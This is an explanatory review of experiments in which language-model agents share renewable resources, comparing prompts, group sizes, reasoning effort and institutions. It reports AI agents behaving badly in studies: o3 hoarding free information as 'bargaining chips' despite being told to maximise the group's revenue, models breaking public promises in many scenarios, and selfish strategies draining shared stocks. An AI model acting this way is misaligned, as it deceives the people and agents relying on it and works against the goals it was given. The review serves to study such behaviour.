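Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The prompt included one adjective that the strategy had to fit. The adjective was "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial" in the collective instruction, and "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish" in the selfish one. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies under each instruction, all at low reasoning effort.

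Players are anonymous and cannot communicate. The prompt describes the others as strategies from other AI systems, with no shared norms or agreed plan. A program can use the number of players who held back in each previous round, and in the harvesting game it can also read the stock. Willis and colleagues discarded programs that crashed but kept those with poor strategic logic, because that logic is part of what they wanted to measure.

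### A stock that one bad round can destroy

In the harvesting game, n users share a stock S that starts at its capacity k. Each round, a restrained user takes S/(2n) and an intensive user takes twice as much, S/n. If c of the users show restraint, the harvest leaves

R = S × c/(2n)

and the next round starts with a stock of

min(k, R + 2R(1 − R/k)).

If everyone shows restraint when the stock is full, half of it remains. That half grows by 2 × k/2 × ½, or k/2, which fills the stock again. If everyone takes intensively, c is zero and nothing remains to regrow, so one such round destroys the stock permanently.

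Between these extremes, a small remaining stock can at most triple in a round. A badly depleted stock therefore recovers only if users leave more than a third of it, which requires more than two thirds of them to hold back. This is at least three users in a group of four, or 43 in a group of 64.

Restraint takes less skill here than in GovSim or the energy experiment. A restrained user takes a share of whatever is left, so its harvest shrinks with the stock, and the model never has to work out a safe amount. But the only other action is to take double, so a user can't take slightly too much.

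### How the instruction changes the strategies

Willis and colleagues compared the strategies by running every program through all the choices three opponents could make in a seven-round game, a total of 5,461 situations. The table shows how often the programs cooperated, which in the harvesting game means showing restraint. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute.

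| Model and instruction | Harvesting | Public goods | Collective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, collective | 51% | 68% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish | 28% | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective | 33% | 39% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish | 12% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, collective | 67% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish | 15% | 9% | 24% |

The instruction clearly matters, but these figures don't show how often the programs would hold back in an ordinary game. The number of possible histories quadruples every round, so three quarters of the situations fall in the last round, when nobody needs to save anything for later. In the harvesting game, the group does best if everyone takes intensively in that round. Gemini's collective strategies are the only collective ones that strongly tend to do so, so their 33 percent partly reflects sensible planning.

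The two instructions also produced more similar strategies in the harvesting game than in the public goods game. Willis and colleagues suspect that the programs mostly react to the stock, whatever their instruction. Claude's selfish strategies, for example, harvest aggressively at first but show more restraint in later rounds, probably because the stock is running low by then.

The choice of adjective also matters. In the harvesting game, when the instructions used the word "collective", all three models wrote strategies that were closer to their selfish ones than to their "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial" ones, though the difference was very small for GPT.

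### Mixed groups of up to 256

Willis and colleagues next mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare, the total that all users collect over 20 rounds, on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. In the harvesting game, welfare is zero if everyone takes intensively in the first round and ends with 4 units each. It is 100 percent if everyone holds back for 19 rounds, takes intensively in the last and ends with 42 each. Constant restraint would yield 40 units each, or 95 percent.

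In the harvesting game, Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix of selfish and collective strategies, even when all four were selfish. But its groups of 64 reached only 50 percent, about 23 units each, when all the strategies were collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size, but their groups with a selfish majority did worse as group size increased.

Gemini's strategies may fail in large groups because their conditions for restraint are too strict. In the public goods game, its typical collective strategy was close to contributing only if all three others had done so in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing if at least one other had. Suppose every other user has a 5 percent chance of taking intensively. Three others will all hold back 86 percent of the time, but 63 others will do so only 4 percent of the time, so a rule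 as strict as Gemini's would rarely allow restraint in a group of 64. This explanation is uncertain, since strategies in the harvesting game depend more on the stock than on what others did.

No model was the most robust in every game. In the public goods game, Gemini's all-selfish groups still did well, but welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed once the share of collective strategies fell to around 40 percent. In the collective-risk game, groups did best when about half their strategies were collective, and contributed more than they needed to when the share was higher.

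### When users copy whoever does better

People who use AI assistants can change their model or their instructions if someone else's seem to work better. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two instructions. Every generation has four steps:

1. Users play in random groups of 4 or 64 until everyone has played four games. The simulation rescales each user's total to a score between 0 and 1.
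2. Each user looks at one other user, chosen at random, and copies that user's model and instruction with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). Here d is the other user's score minus their own, and β sets how much the difference matters.
3. Each user's model and instruction both have a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random.
4. Anyone whose model or instruction has changed draws a new program from the matching set.

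With β at 1, users copy someone with an equal score half the time, and a user who scored 0 copies one who scored 1 only 73 percent of the time. The pressure to copy higher scorers is therefore slight in any one generation, but its effect accumulates over 2,000 generations. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations across 100 runs.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
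|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |

In the harvesting game, users in groups of four collected about 39 units each, and users in groups of 64 about 10.

The small groups' success depended at least as much on the model as on the instruction. About 84 percent of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between collective and selfish instructions. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, so that scores mattered more, 87 percent of users chose Gemini with a selfish instruction, and welfare rose to 94 percent. In groups of 64, the same change raised the share of users who chose GPT with a selfish instruction from 29 to 61 percent, and welfare fell to 8 percent.

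The researchers assumed the imitation rule rather than observing it in real users. People also keep an assistant out of loyalty or because switching is a nuisance, and the simulation leaves this out. It shows which way copying success would push a population, but not how quickly real users would move.

### Why small groups protect restraint

In a small group, a greedy user bears much of the damage it causes. Suppose one user takes intensively in all 20 rounds while everyone else always shows restraint. By the game's equations, the stock in a group of four falls below half by the 13th round. The greedy user collects about 46 units, compared with 40 if it had held back. In a group of 64, the stock never falls below 98 percent of capacity, and the greedy user collects about 79 units.

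A greedy user therefore gains 15 percent in the small group and 97 percent in the large one. In the small group, the gain also disappears quickly if the others stop holding back in response.

Willis and colleagues suggest a different reason, group selection. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of collective users, and these groups may do so well that others copy them, even if collective users do worse than selfish ones in mixed groups. When half of all users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four is entirely collective, while a group of 64 almost never is.

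One of the paper's checks gives this explanation little support. Each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should largely average out lucky groupings. In groups of four, welfare in the harvesting game fell only from 91 to 90 percent, and the share of collective users from 56 to 54 percent. A user's effect on its own group doesn't average out over more games, so it is the more likely reason.

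Population size also has an effect separate from group size. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the group at six players and varied the size of the population. Each player in their game decides how much of 40 units to put into a shared pool. If the pool falls short of 120, the players may all lose whatever they kept. When the population was a single group of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. With 30 agents mixing across games, imitation favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk of loss was moderate or high. Willis and colleagues had 512 users in every simulation, so their poor results came from the number of users sharing each resource, not from the size of the population.

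### How much the word "selfish" explains

Neither the selfish instruction nor group size alone can explain the collapse. Gemini's selfish strategies kept the stock healthy in groups of four, and Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well even in groups of 256. The worst results occurred only in large groups with many selfish users, except with Gemini, whose large groups did poorly under either instruction.

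Willis and colleagues had no condition without an adjective, so their results don't show whether the selfish words made the strategies greedier than usual or the collective words made them more generous. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, an earlier study by Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), included a neutral attitude but used the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

Even a neutral instruction may not be a good baseline. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told some groups of three agents in GovSim's fishery how they related to one another. In 11 of 12 comparisons, groups told that every relation was neutral scored worse on sustainability than groups whose prompts didn't mention relations.

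Huynh and colleagues come closer to isolating a selfish goal. They started with a plainly worded prompt that stated no goal, then added an opening that described a paid experiment and told the player to care only about its own earnings.

The new opening mainly reduced contributions that achieved nothing. When there was no risk of loss, the selfish goal cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. When the risk was 90 percent, four of the five models still gave at least their fair share of 20 units. Qwen3-235B gave only about 10, and its groups never reached the target. Huynh and colleagues didn't test a goal of helping the group, so some of the change may come from stating any goal at all.

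A self-interested agent can also raise its own payoff without greatly reducing the group's total. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave copies of Gemma-3-12B different personas in a game where four agents either harvest apples or clean up the waste that stops apples from growing. When the agents could not exchange messages, an agent that maximised only its own payoff earned 4.03 a round, while its three benevolent companions earned 1.72 each. The group's total was 9.19, close to the 9.38 total for a group of three payoff-maximisers and one benevolent agent.

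The effect of such wording may also depend on scarcity. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* reports an experiment in which agents voted on a law that would remove them from a fishing community. The ballots differed only in a short note, which might urge the agent to put the community or itself first, or state a fact about the situation. Across five of these conditions, approval varied by less than 9 percentage points when fish were plentiful and by nearly 90 when the lake couldn't feed everyone. The agents were voting rather than harvesting, but the results suggest that a test with plentiful resources could miss most of an instruction's effect.

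### Programs and agents that decide each round

GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also managed households in the energy experiment, where groups of four drained the reserve under scarcity. The energy prompt told agents to keep their own household supplied but never called them selfish. Yet in another experiment, also with groups of four, Gemini preserved the stock when its prompt did call it selfish.

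Several differences between the two tasks could explain this. A model that writes a strategy sees the complete rules, including the growth formula and the number of rounds, and can plan for a falling stock before the game begins. The energy agents received a misleading description of renewal and decided one round at a time. Their households also needed a certain amount of energy, while users in the harvesting game lose only income by holding back.

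Unlike a fixed program, agents that decide each round can revise their plans, but they may still find large groups difficult even when nobody is selfish. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) describes a guessing game in which players saw only how the group as a whole was doing. People and language models both did worse in larger groups, and the decline was often steeper for the models. In larger groups, more people kept the same guess throughout a game, which no language-model agent ever did, and this left fewer players who had to coordinate.

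## Whether stronger models and longer reasoning conserve more

More reasoning can help a model preserve a shared resource, but not reliably. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated their main condition at ρ = 1.2 with high reasoning effort, and only Gemini clearly improved. The table gives average reserve gaps over ten runs.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.165 |
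| Gemini | 0.455 | 0.102 | 0.00002 |
| Grok | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.578 |

The average reserve still fell below its sustaining level with all three models.

Gemini's reserve was probably still running down at the end. In the same kind of simulation as before, agents that followed the simple rule but each curtailed about 0.31 kilowatt-hours a night, two thirds of the 0.46 needed to preserve the reserve, would produce a gap of 0.102. The simulated reserve would end round 24 at about half its sustaining level and run out around round 28, so Gemini's agents may only have delayed the depletion.

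Grok's gap at high effort is almost exactly the 0.582 that the simple rule produces. If its agents had requested everything they lacked only because they hadn't thought about it, more reasoning should have changed their requests. Either they thought about it and reached the same answer, or the effort setting barely changed how they reasoned.

The settings also aren't fully comparable. At high effort, the researchers doubled the maximum output for GPT and Gemini to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but Grok had that limit at both effort levels.

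### Why reasoning can push either way

An agent that reasons for longer may forecast the reserve more accurately. It could then see that a small cut now prevents a shortfall of 2.75 kilowatt-hours on every later night, which is a reason to take less. But it may also get better at working out what is best for itself given what the others do, which is often to take more.

As calculated earlier, a household at a ρ of 1.2 does better over 24 rounds by taking everything it lacks, whether or not the other three hold back. An agent that worked this out would take everything it lacked, unless it expected many more than 24 rounds.

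An agent might also take less if it were told the others were copies of itself, since they would probably reach the same conclusion. The prompt says only that they have the same role.

Larger models generally did better in GovSim in 2024. Reasoning seems to help more where agents can agree on a plan. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* reports that in the harshest setting of a self-governing version of GovSim, extended reasoning raised the share of groups that lasted without anyone starving from 2.5 to 27.5 percent.

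### Reasoning models in a public goods game

A public goods game has no stock to forecast, so longer reasoning mostly helps an agent judge its own payoff. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play such a game for 15 rounds without exchanging messages.

Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, joins one of two groups and decides how much to contribute. The software multiplies a group's contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally among its members. If all seven agents are in the same group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

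One of the groups also allows sanctions. A member can spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away, and each agent gets a second allowance of 20 tokens for sanctions. Including that allowance, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
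|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models don't reason at length before they answer, and none of them ever gave 5 tokens or fewer. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". That is correct for a single agent in a single round, but groups of o1-mini agents ended up with less than groups of any of the first four models.

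These models differ in much more than how they reason, so the three effort levels of o3-mini are a cleaner comparison. As effort rose, its agents contributed more but earned less. At high effort they averaged 37 tokens a round, less than they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably lowered their earnings, because each token spent on it destroys four in total, and the ratio of punishments to rewards rose with effort. However, the high-effort figures come from a single run, as do o1-preview's.

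The energy agents' prompt told them to look after their own supply, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal. A model that maximised its own payoff had adopted that goal without being told to, so some of the differences between models may reflect how each interpreted its task rather than how well it reasoned.

The damage is also easier to undo than in a renewable reserve. Agents that contribute nothing for nine rounds can still get the full benefit of contributing in the tenth, because every round begins with new tokens.

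### When a correct calculation changes nothing

More accurate reasoning may also not change what a model does. In their threshold game, Huynh and colleagues asked models which plan would pay better on average: contributing a fair share and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. The right answer changes when the risk of losing everything passes 50 percent. Several models changed their answer correctly, but their contributions in the game stayed about the same. Even when the prompt told the models to care only about their own earnings, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk.

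Each model also played with five scripted partners that never contributed, which put the target out of reach. The best response was to give nothing, but no model did so consistently. As with Llama-3-70B in GovSim, a model's ability to work out an answer was a poor predictor of whether it would act on that answer.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes the conflict of interest between agents. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Requesting and sending a piece are both free, and the sender keeps its own copy. The prompt instructs every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue.

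A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79 percent as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65 percent, o3-mini 50 percent, and the more capable o3 17 percent.

Stronger models do not necessarily cooperate less. The lowest score, 6 percent, came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Across all eight models, performance barely correlated (r = 0.16) with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which model's answer is better. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship in either direction.

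To find out why o3 did so badly, the researchers automated each half of the exchange in turn. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. It reached 15 percent when it only had to answer requests made by software.

o3's private notes suggest a reason. In 39 percent of them, the model wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, which Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did in theirs. One note read, "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." A small bonus for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output.

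The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. It answered about 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game, but its output fell from 50 to 17 percent of the maximum when software made the requests. Yadav and colleagues count the drop as a failure to cooperate, though the agents may just have handled the large number of automatic requests badly.

The behaviour of o3 here doesn't predict that it would drain a reserve, because information doesn't run out when someone uses it and the energy agents have nothing to bargain with. In Borah's pool game, groups of o3 agents survived all five runs.

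### Claims from crowding games

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) makes the broadest claim against capable agents. It reports that more sophisticated groups of seven agents overload a resource more often when it is scarce and less often when it is plentiful. The experiment doesn't test reasoning.

The agents run on models with 124 to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2. A model's input is only a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", with no mention of a resource, and the model predicts the next digit. Other software adds up the probabilities of the digits within capacity, adjusts the total according to whether the agent tends to follow or oppose its model's predictions, and makes a random yes-or-no choice weighted by the result.

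"Sophistication" means using different models in one group, letting each agent's tendency to follow its predictions change with experience, and letting agents form factions. Software outside the models handles the last two. The least sophisticated group did best under scarcity. It was a mathematical baseline in which each agent requests access with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Average demand therefore equals capacity from the start, while the other groups had to find that level.

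Capacity also stays the same every round, no matter how many agents requested it in the previous round. The agents therefore have no stock to deplete, and an overload is a form of congestion.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a companion test with much larger models, which Johnson cites as evidence that size doesn't solve the problem. Three or four agents know the capacity and the size of the group, and each decides every round whether to request one unit. With four agents and a capacity of two, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8 percent. Four agents flipping coins would do so in 31 percent.

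Mori and Johnson concede that the runs with large and small models may also have differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents, and that they ran no significance tests on the difference. Personality alone could easily account for the difference, since in groups of three large-model agents with a capacity of one, overload ranged from 25 percent when all were cautious to 89 percent when all were optimists.

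The figure of 72.5 percent is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results, and at least one of the two is wrong if both describe the same runs. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent means the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models belong to a cluster of 42 agents that contributed in only 21 percent of rounds on average. Even if the rest of the cluster never contributed, those 20 agents could have averaged at most 48 percent.

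Even a sound version of this test would reveal little about conservation. With a capacity of two, the four agents do best if two request and two don't, but agents that reason alike tend to make the same choice. Users of a renewable reserve don't need to split up this way, because they can all hold back by the same amount.

### Tests on newer models

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested recent models by having five copies of each share an orchard without being able to send messages. A picked apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby, and faster when there are more of them. Apples also ripen and rot, and the agents have to discover how colour and ripeness affect their reward and regrowth. They play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same hidden rules and keep notes between trials.

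Teams of all eight models eventually emptied the orchard. All of them earned more than a scripted program that eats apples as fast as it can, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol earned clearly more, and Opus 5.5 earned the most. Every trial stops after 400 steps, so a team loses little by emptying the orchard near the end. Its earnings are therefore better evidence of restraint than whether any apples survived.

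The stronger models may have earned more because they limited their harvests, worked out the hidden rules, or both. Each model played only three versions of the orchard, and Google's only entry was the open model Gemma 4 31B. Most of the other evidence on shared renewable resources comes from smaller or older models.

Models differ in disposition as well as ability, which further complicates comparisons between them. *Social Priors* (2026) describes fishing groups whose agents all came from the same original model but were trained further, making some groups prosocial and others antisocial. The prosocial groups kept the fish stock going for substantially longer.

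## What makes agents hold back

Agents that cannot exchange messages sometimes preserve a shared resource if the prompt changes how they think about it. Yuan and colleagues removed the group chat from GovSim and compared seven ways for an agent to reason before it harvests. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, played each game 50 times with extended thinking turned off. The agents could still see one another's earlier harvests.

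The table shows how much of the 12 months the pool lasted on average. The last column is the group's total harvest, out of a possible 600 units.

| What the prompt asks each agent to do | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the situation and act | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% | 26.5% | 155 |
| Choose the option that stands out | 36.8% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 20.2% | 143 |
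| Reject choices that rest on an arbitrary convention | 84.2% | 49.7% | 43.7% | 59.2% | 342 |
| Predict the others' next actions and respond | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 207 |
| Infer the others' intentions and complement them | 29.2% | 11.8% | 8.3% | 16.4% | 117 |
| Test hypotheses about the others' strategies | 80.7% | 35.8% | 23.0% | 46.5% | 262 |
| Work out a share from the situation and a public role | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 400 |

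With plain reasoning, the pool lasted just over three months. When each agent worked out its own share, it lasted more than ten.

### How a prediction can empty the lake

Suppose an agent expects each of the other four to take 20 tons from a full lake, leaving 20 tons that it could take now. If it took only its safe share of 10, the 10 left would grow to 20 by the next month, and it could expect only 4 of those if everyone took an equal share. It would get 14 tons by holding back instead of 20. If all five agents reason this way, they empty the lake in the first month, as each of them expected.

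Expecting restraint is also self-fulfilling. An agent that expects the others to take 10 tons each earns about twice as much by taking 10 tons too, all year, as by emptying the lake at once. So predicting what the others will do leads to the lake's collapse only if agents expect each other to take too much, and no agent can check its prediction before the first harvest.

Yuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that predicting what others will do gives an agent a reason to harvest first. Agents that inferred one another's intentions did worse than agents that just reasoned about the situation, and ruined the river in the first month of all 50 pollution games. But agents that predicted the others' next actions lasted slightly longer on average than those that just reasoned about the situation, and agents that tested hypotheses about the others lasted much longer.

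Agents made two different mistakes in their first harvests in the pasture game. Some plain reasoners worked out how much grass would grow back, and each took that whole amount, half the pasture, as if nobody else were there. The agents that predicted next actions or inferred intentions expected others to graze heavily and tried to graze before them.

Copies of one model also predict each other badly when they need to act differently. In the ball-collecting task, agents that had to choose different balls guessed their partner's choice correctly only about 30 percent of the time, and seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't help. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that imagines a copy of itself only reproduces its own reasoning, including its uncertainty.

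### Working out a share

Under the most successful prompt, which Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene, the agent skips the prediction and considers whether the agents' work overlaps or is already divided, and whether the task requires them to act together, take turns or split something up. It then plans for the whole group and carries out its own part, which it identifies by a public role. In GovSim, this role is just a label from A0 to A4.

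Identical agents need such a label when they have to do different things. If two agents choose among eight balls with the same probabilities, they will pick the same ball at least one time in eight. The chance that they clear the table in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 percent. With the labels "leader" and "follower" and the new prompt, the agents finished within ten steps almost every time.

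The labels hardly matter on the lake, where everyone's share is the same size, but they matter more when equal shares are impossible. If 100 agents share a pool of 100 units, the safe share is half a unit, but agents can harvest only whole units, so the pool survives only if half of them take one unit and the rest take nothing.

Large groups were difficult for every method. Yuan and colleagues kept the pool at 100 units as they added agents. With the new prompt, groups of up to 20 preserved the lake and the pasture as well as groups of five did, and with 50 agents these resources still lasted more than half the year. By that size, nearly all the groups using other methods had collapsed. Prediction also became impractical in groups of 100, where agents that tested hypotheses about the others lost 48 percent of their decisions because their reasoning ran too long or the software couldn't read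 it.

Removing either question from the prompt lowered average survival in GovSim, from 85 percent to 68 percent without the question about the task and to 58 percent without the question about roles. Without the role question, the agents tended to divide the whole pool among themselves instead of only the half that was safe to take.

Hiding the other agents' past harvests made no significant difference. The method might therefore suit the energy experiment, where households never learn what the others have taken, but nobody has tried it there.

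The same mistake, dividing the whole pool instead of the safe half, also ended many longer games. Over 120 months, the fishing groups kept the lake going until the game was nearly over, but half of the pasture groups had failed by month 12 and half of the river pollution groups by month 28. In a typical month these agents took almost exactly the safe half, but splitting the entire pool in a single month was enough to ruin it, because the resource couldn't recover. If the risk of failure was the same every month, it was about 6 percent for the pasture groups and 2.4 percent for the river groups. A similar mistake does less damage to the energy reserve, because no household can request more than its shortfall.

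### How much of the answer the prompt gives away

Yuan and colleagues left out a hint from the original GovSim study that states the safe limit, because they wanted the agents to work out the limit themselves. But their own prompt also contains hints. In it, they tell agents to take only their share of anything the agents can't all use at once, assure each one that "the other agents take the complement, so you never collide", and say that all the agents reason alike.

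The agents still have to count the users and realise that only half the pool is safe to take. But they can largely tell from the prompt whether the others will hold back, which a self-interested agent would otherwise have to guess.

Telling agents to divide the resource isn't enough by itself to prevent overuse. When Yuan and colleagues added both questions, including the instruction to divide, to the prompt for agents that predict next actions, average survival rose only from 32 to 39 percent. These agents still acted on their forecasts, so the remaining difference may come from what each agent believes about the others. This fits the idea that distrust causes much of the overuse, at least in this model. A more direct test would add only the assurance about the others to the plain prompt.

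### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

The hint that Yuan and colleagues left out comes from a test of universalisation, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone took it. One large catch may do little damage, but the lake would be emptied if every fisherman took as much. The idea goes back to Kant, and psychologists have found that people use it to judge behaviour in social dilemmas.

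Piatti and colleagues gave agents a sentence warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which the software calculated from the current stock. With this sentence, Llama-3-70B's fishing groups lasted all year. Across models and games, groups given the sentence lasted four months longer on average, and each agent collected an average of 29 more units over the year. These averages exclude Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to test again, and two combinations of model and game that lasted the full year without the sentence.

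The sentence prompts the agent to think about everyone's behaviour and also gives it the right number. An agent could treat that number as a limit without any moral reasoning, so a comparison with the ordinary game can't separate the two effects.

In either case, the groups had probably failed because many of their agents hadn't considered the limit. The sentence helped even though it didn't remove the temptation to overfish slightly and let the others make up for it. Agents that understood the game and overfished out of calculated self-interest would have learned nothing new from it. Llama-3-70B fits this explanation, since it could work out the limit when asked but ignored it when choosing a catch.

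*Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* describes a test in which language-model agents share limited computing resources, and some are prompted to act only on rules that everyone could follow. The models could reproduce this kind of reasoning to some extent, but the results depended on how the prompt described a Kantian agent. In some cases, weaker models appeared to do better than stronger ones.

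### Kantian equilibrium

Economists have a formal version of universalisation called Kantian equilibrium, developed by John Roemer, in which each user makes the choice it would want everyone to make. No user would gain if everyone changed their choice together, whereas in an ordinary equilibrium no user would gain by changing alone. On GovSim's full lake, each agent's Kantian choice is the safe catch of 10 tons a month, because every agent ends the year with less if all five take more.

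The social planner in the energy experiment makes the same kind of comparison. It gives four identical households one policy, so the policy with the smallest combined loss is the one each household would want all four to follow. Kantian households would therefore have kept the reserve healthy even at a γ of 0.90, where ordinary self-interested households deplete it.

Simple programs can learn this kind of choice without a language model. In *Kant-Q*, each agent keeps a table of what every possible catch is worth at every stock level. An ordinary learning program updates its table after each month, but a Kant-Q agent updates only when every agent has chosen the same catch, so it learns what a catch is worth if everybody takes it.

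The five agents that each caught exactly 120 tons in a year learned this way. A group of 200 agents did equally well on a proportionally larger lake. Ordinary learners, which treated the other agents as part of the environment, emptied the lake in the first month.

The agents achieved this without exchanging messages during play, but they had to agree on a common random seed before training, which made them all try the same catch at the same time. When five agents explored independently, the lake lasted only 5.4 months on average. Each agent picked one of eight catches at random half the time, so the chance that all five would try a particular new catch together in a given step was (1/16)⁵, or about one in a million, and training lasted a million steps.

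Kantian agents are also easy to exploit. A Kant-Q agent learns nothing from months when another agent takes more, so it doesn't detect or punish cheating.

The question of what everyone should do has a clear answer only if the users are alike. For users who differ, Roemer suggested asking what would happen if they all changed their behaviour by the same factor or the same amount. For example, unequal households in a neighbourhood could each cut their flexible electricity demand by the same percentage.

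### Whether agents keep promises

Agents that can message each other can agree on a limit, as people in laboratory experiments often do, but an agreement helps only if the agents keep it.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, keep public promises in six single-round games. In the fishing game, each player catches up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the group catches more than three per player. The model reads all the players' announcements, including its own, then chooses in private. Across all six games, the models broke their promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In most of these cases, their written reasoning showed little or no awareness of this.

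This figure probably overstates the danger to a shared resource. Shi and colleagues wrote the promises themselves and covered every combination, including some that would destroy the lake if kept, such as every player announcing a catch of five. The models often caught fewer fish than they had announced when this would preserve the lake.

In the more relevant cases, where breaking a promise would benefit the model and harm the group, the models broke it 38 percent of the time. That rate is still high, but a model that cheats in a one-round game never has to face the others again. In GovSim, before the next harvest, everyone finds out who overfished.

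### Voting on a norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, replaced conversation with a vote. Their agents share a fishery with logistic growth and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. Each round, every agent proposes a one-sentence norm and the group votes for one, but no agent is forced to follow it. Agents can also see how well some of the others are doing and imitate the successful ones.

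In tests with three models, Gupta and colleagues measured how many of 50 rounds passed before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither the vote nor information about others' success, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only the vote. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds with both, so the information seems to have reduced the vote's benefit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitate short-term winners, especially in groups that start out selfish. In large groups simulated by Willis and colleagues, copying the highest scorer also eliminated restraint.

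The vote's benefit depended on the model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted about 17 rounds, while the other two models' groups lasted about 32.

### Laws that the software enforces

In GovSim-SelfGovern, the game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents can make binding rules. After each harvest, the five agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, fine members, move savings between them or remove someone from the group. The software tests each law on a copy of the game, returns faulty ones for repair and shows the voters a summary. If a majority approves a law, it runs automatically in every later round.

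Eight models each played five runs with lawmaking and five without. Groups could talk in both conditions, so the comparison measures what lawmaking adds to conversation. When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 groups with lawmaking lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 21 of 40 without it. The evidence for this gain of 22.5 percentage points is weak, because the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for six comparisons, and only five of the eight models did better with lawmaking.

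The laws may have worked more by supporting members who had run short than by limiting catches. The reported rate of overshoot was nearly the same with laws (19.8 percent) as without them (20.8 percent).

Laws gave groups little or no advantage when the resource was scarce. When the lake shrank so that its total supply over the run barely met the group's needs, 5 percent of groups avoided starvation, whether or not they had laws. In the harshest setting, where the lake eventually produced 28 units a round and the group needed 35, one of 40 groups with laws avoided starvation and none of those without laws did.

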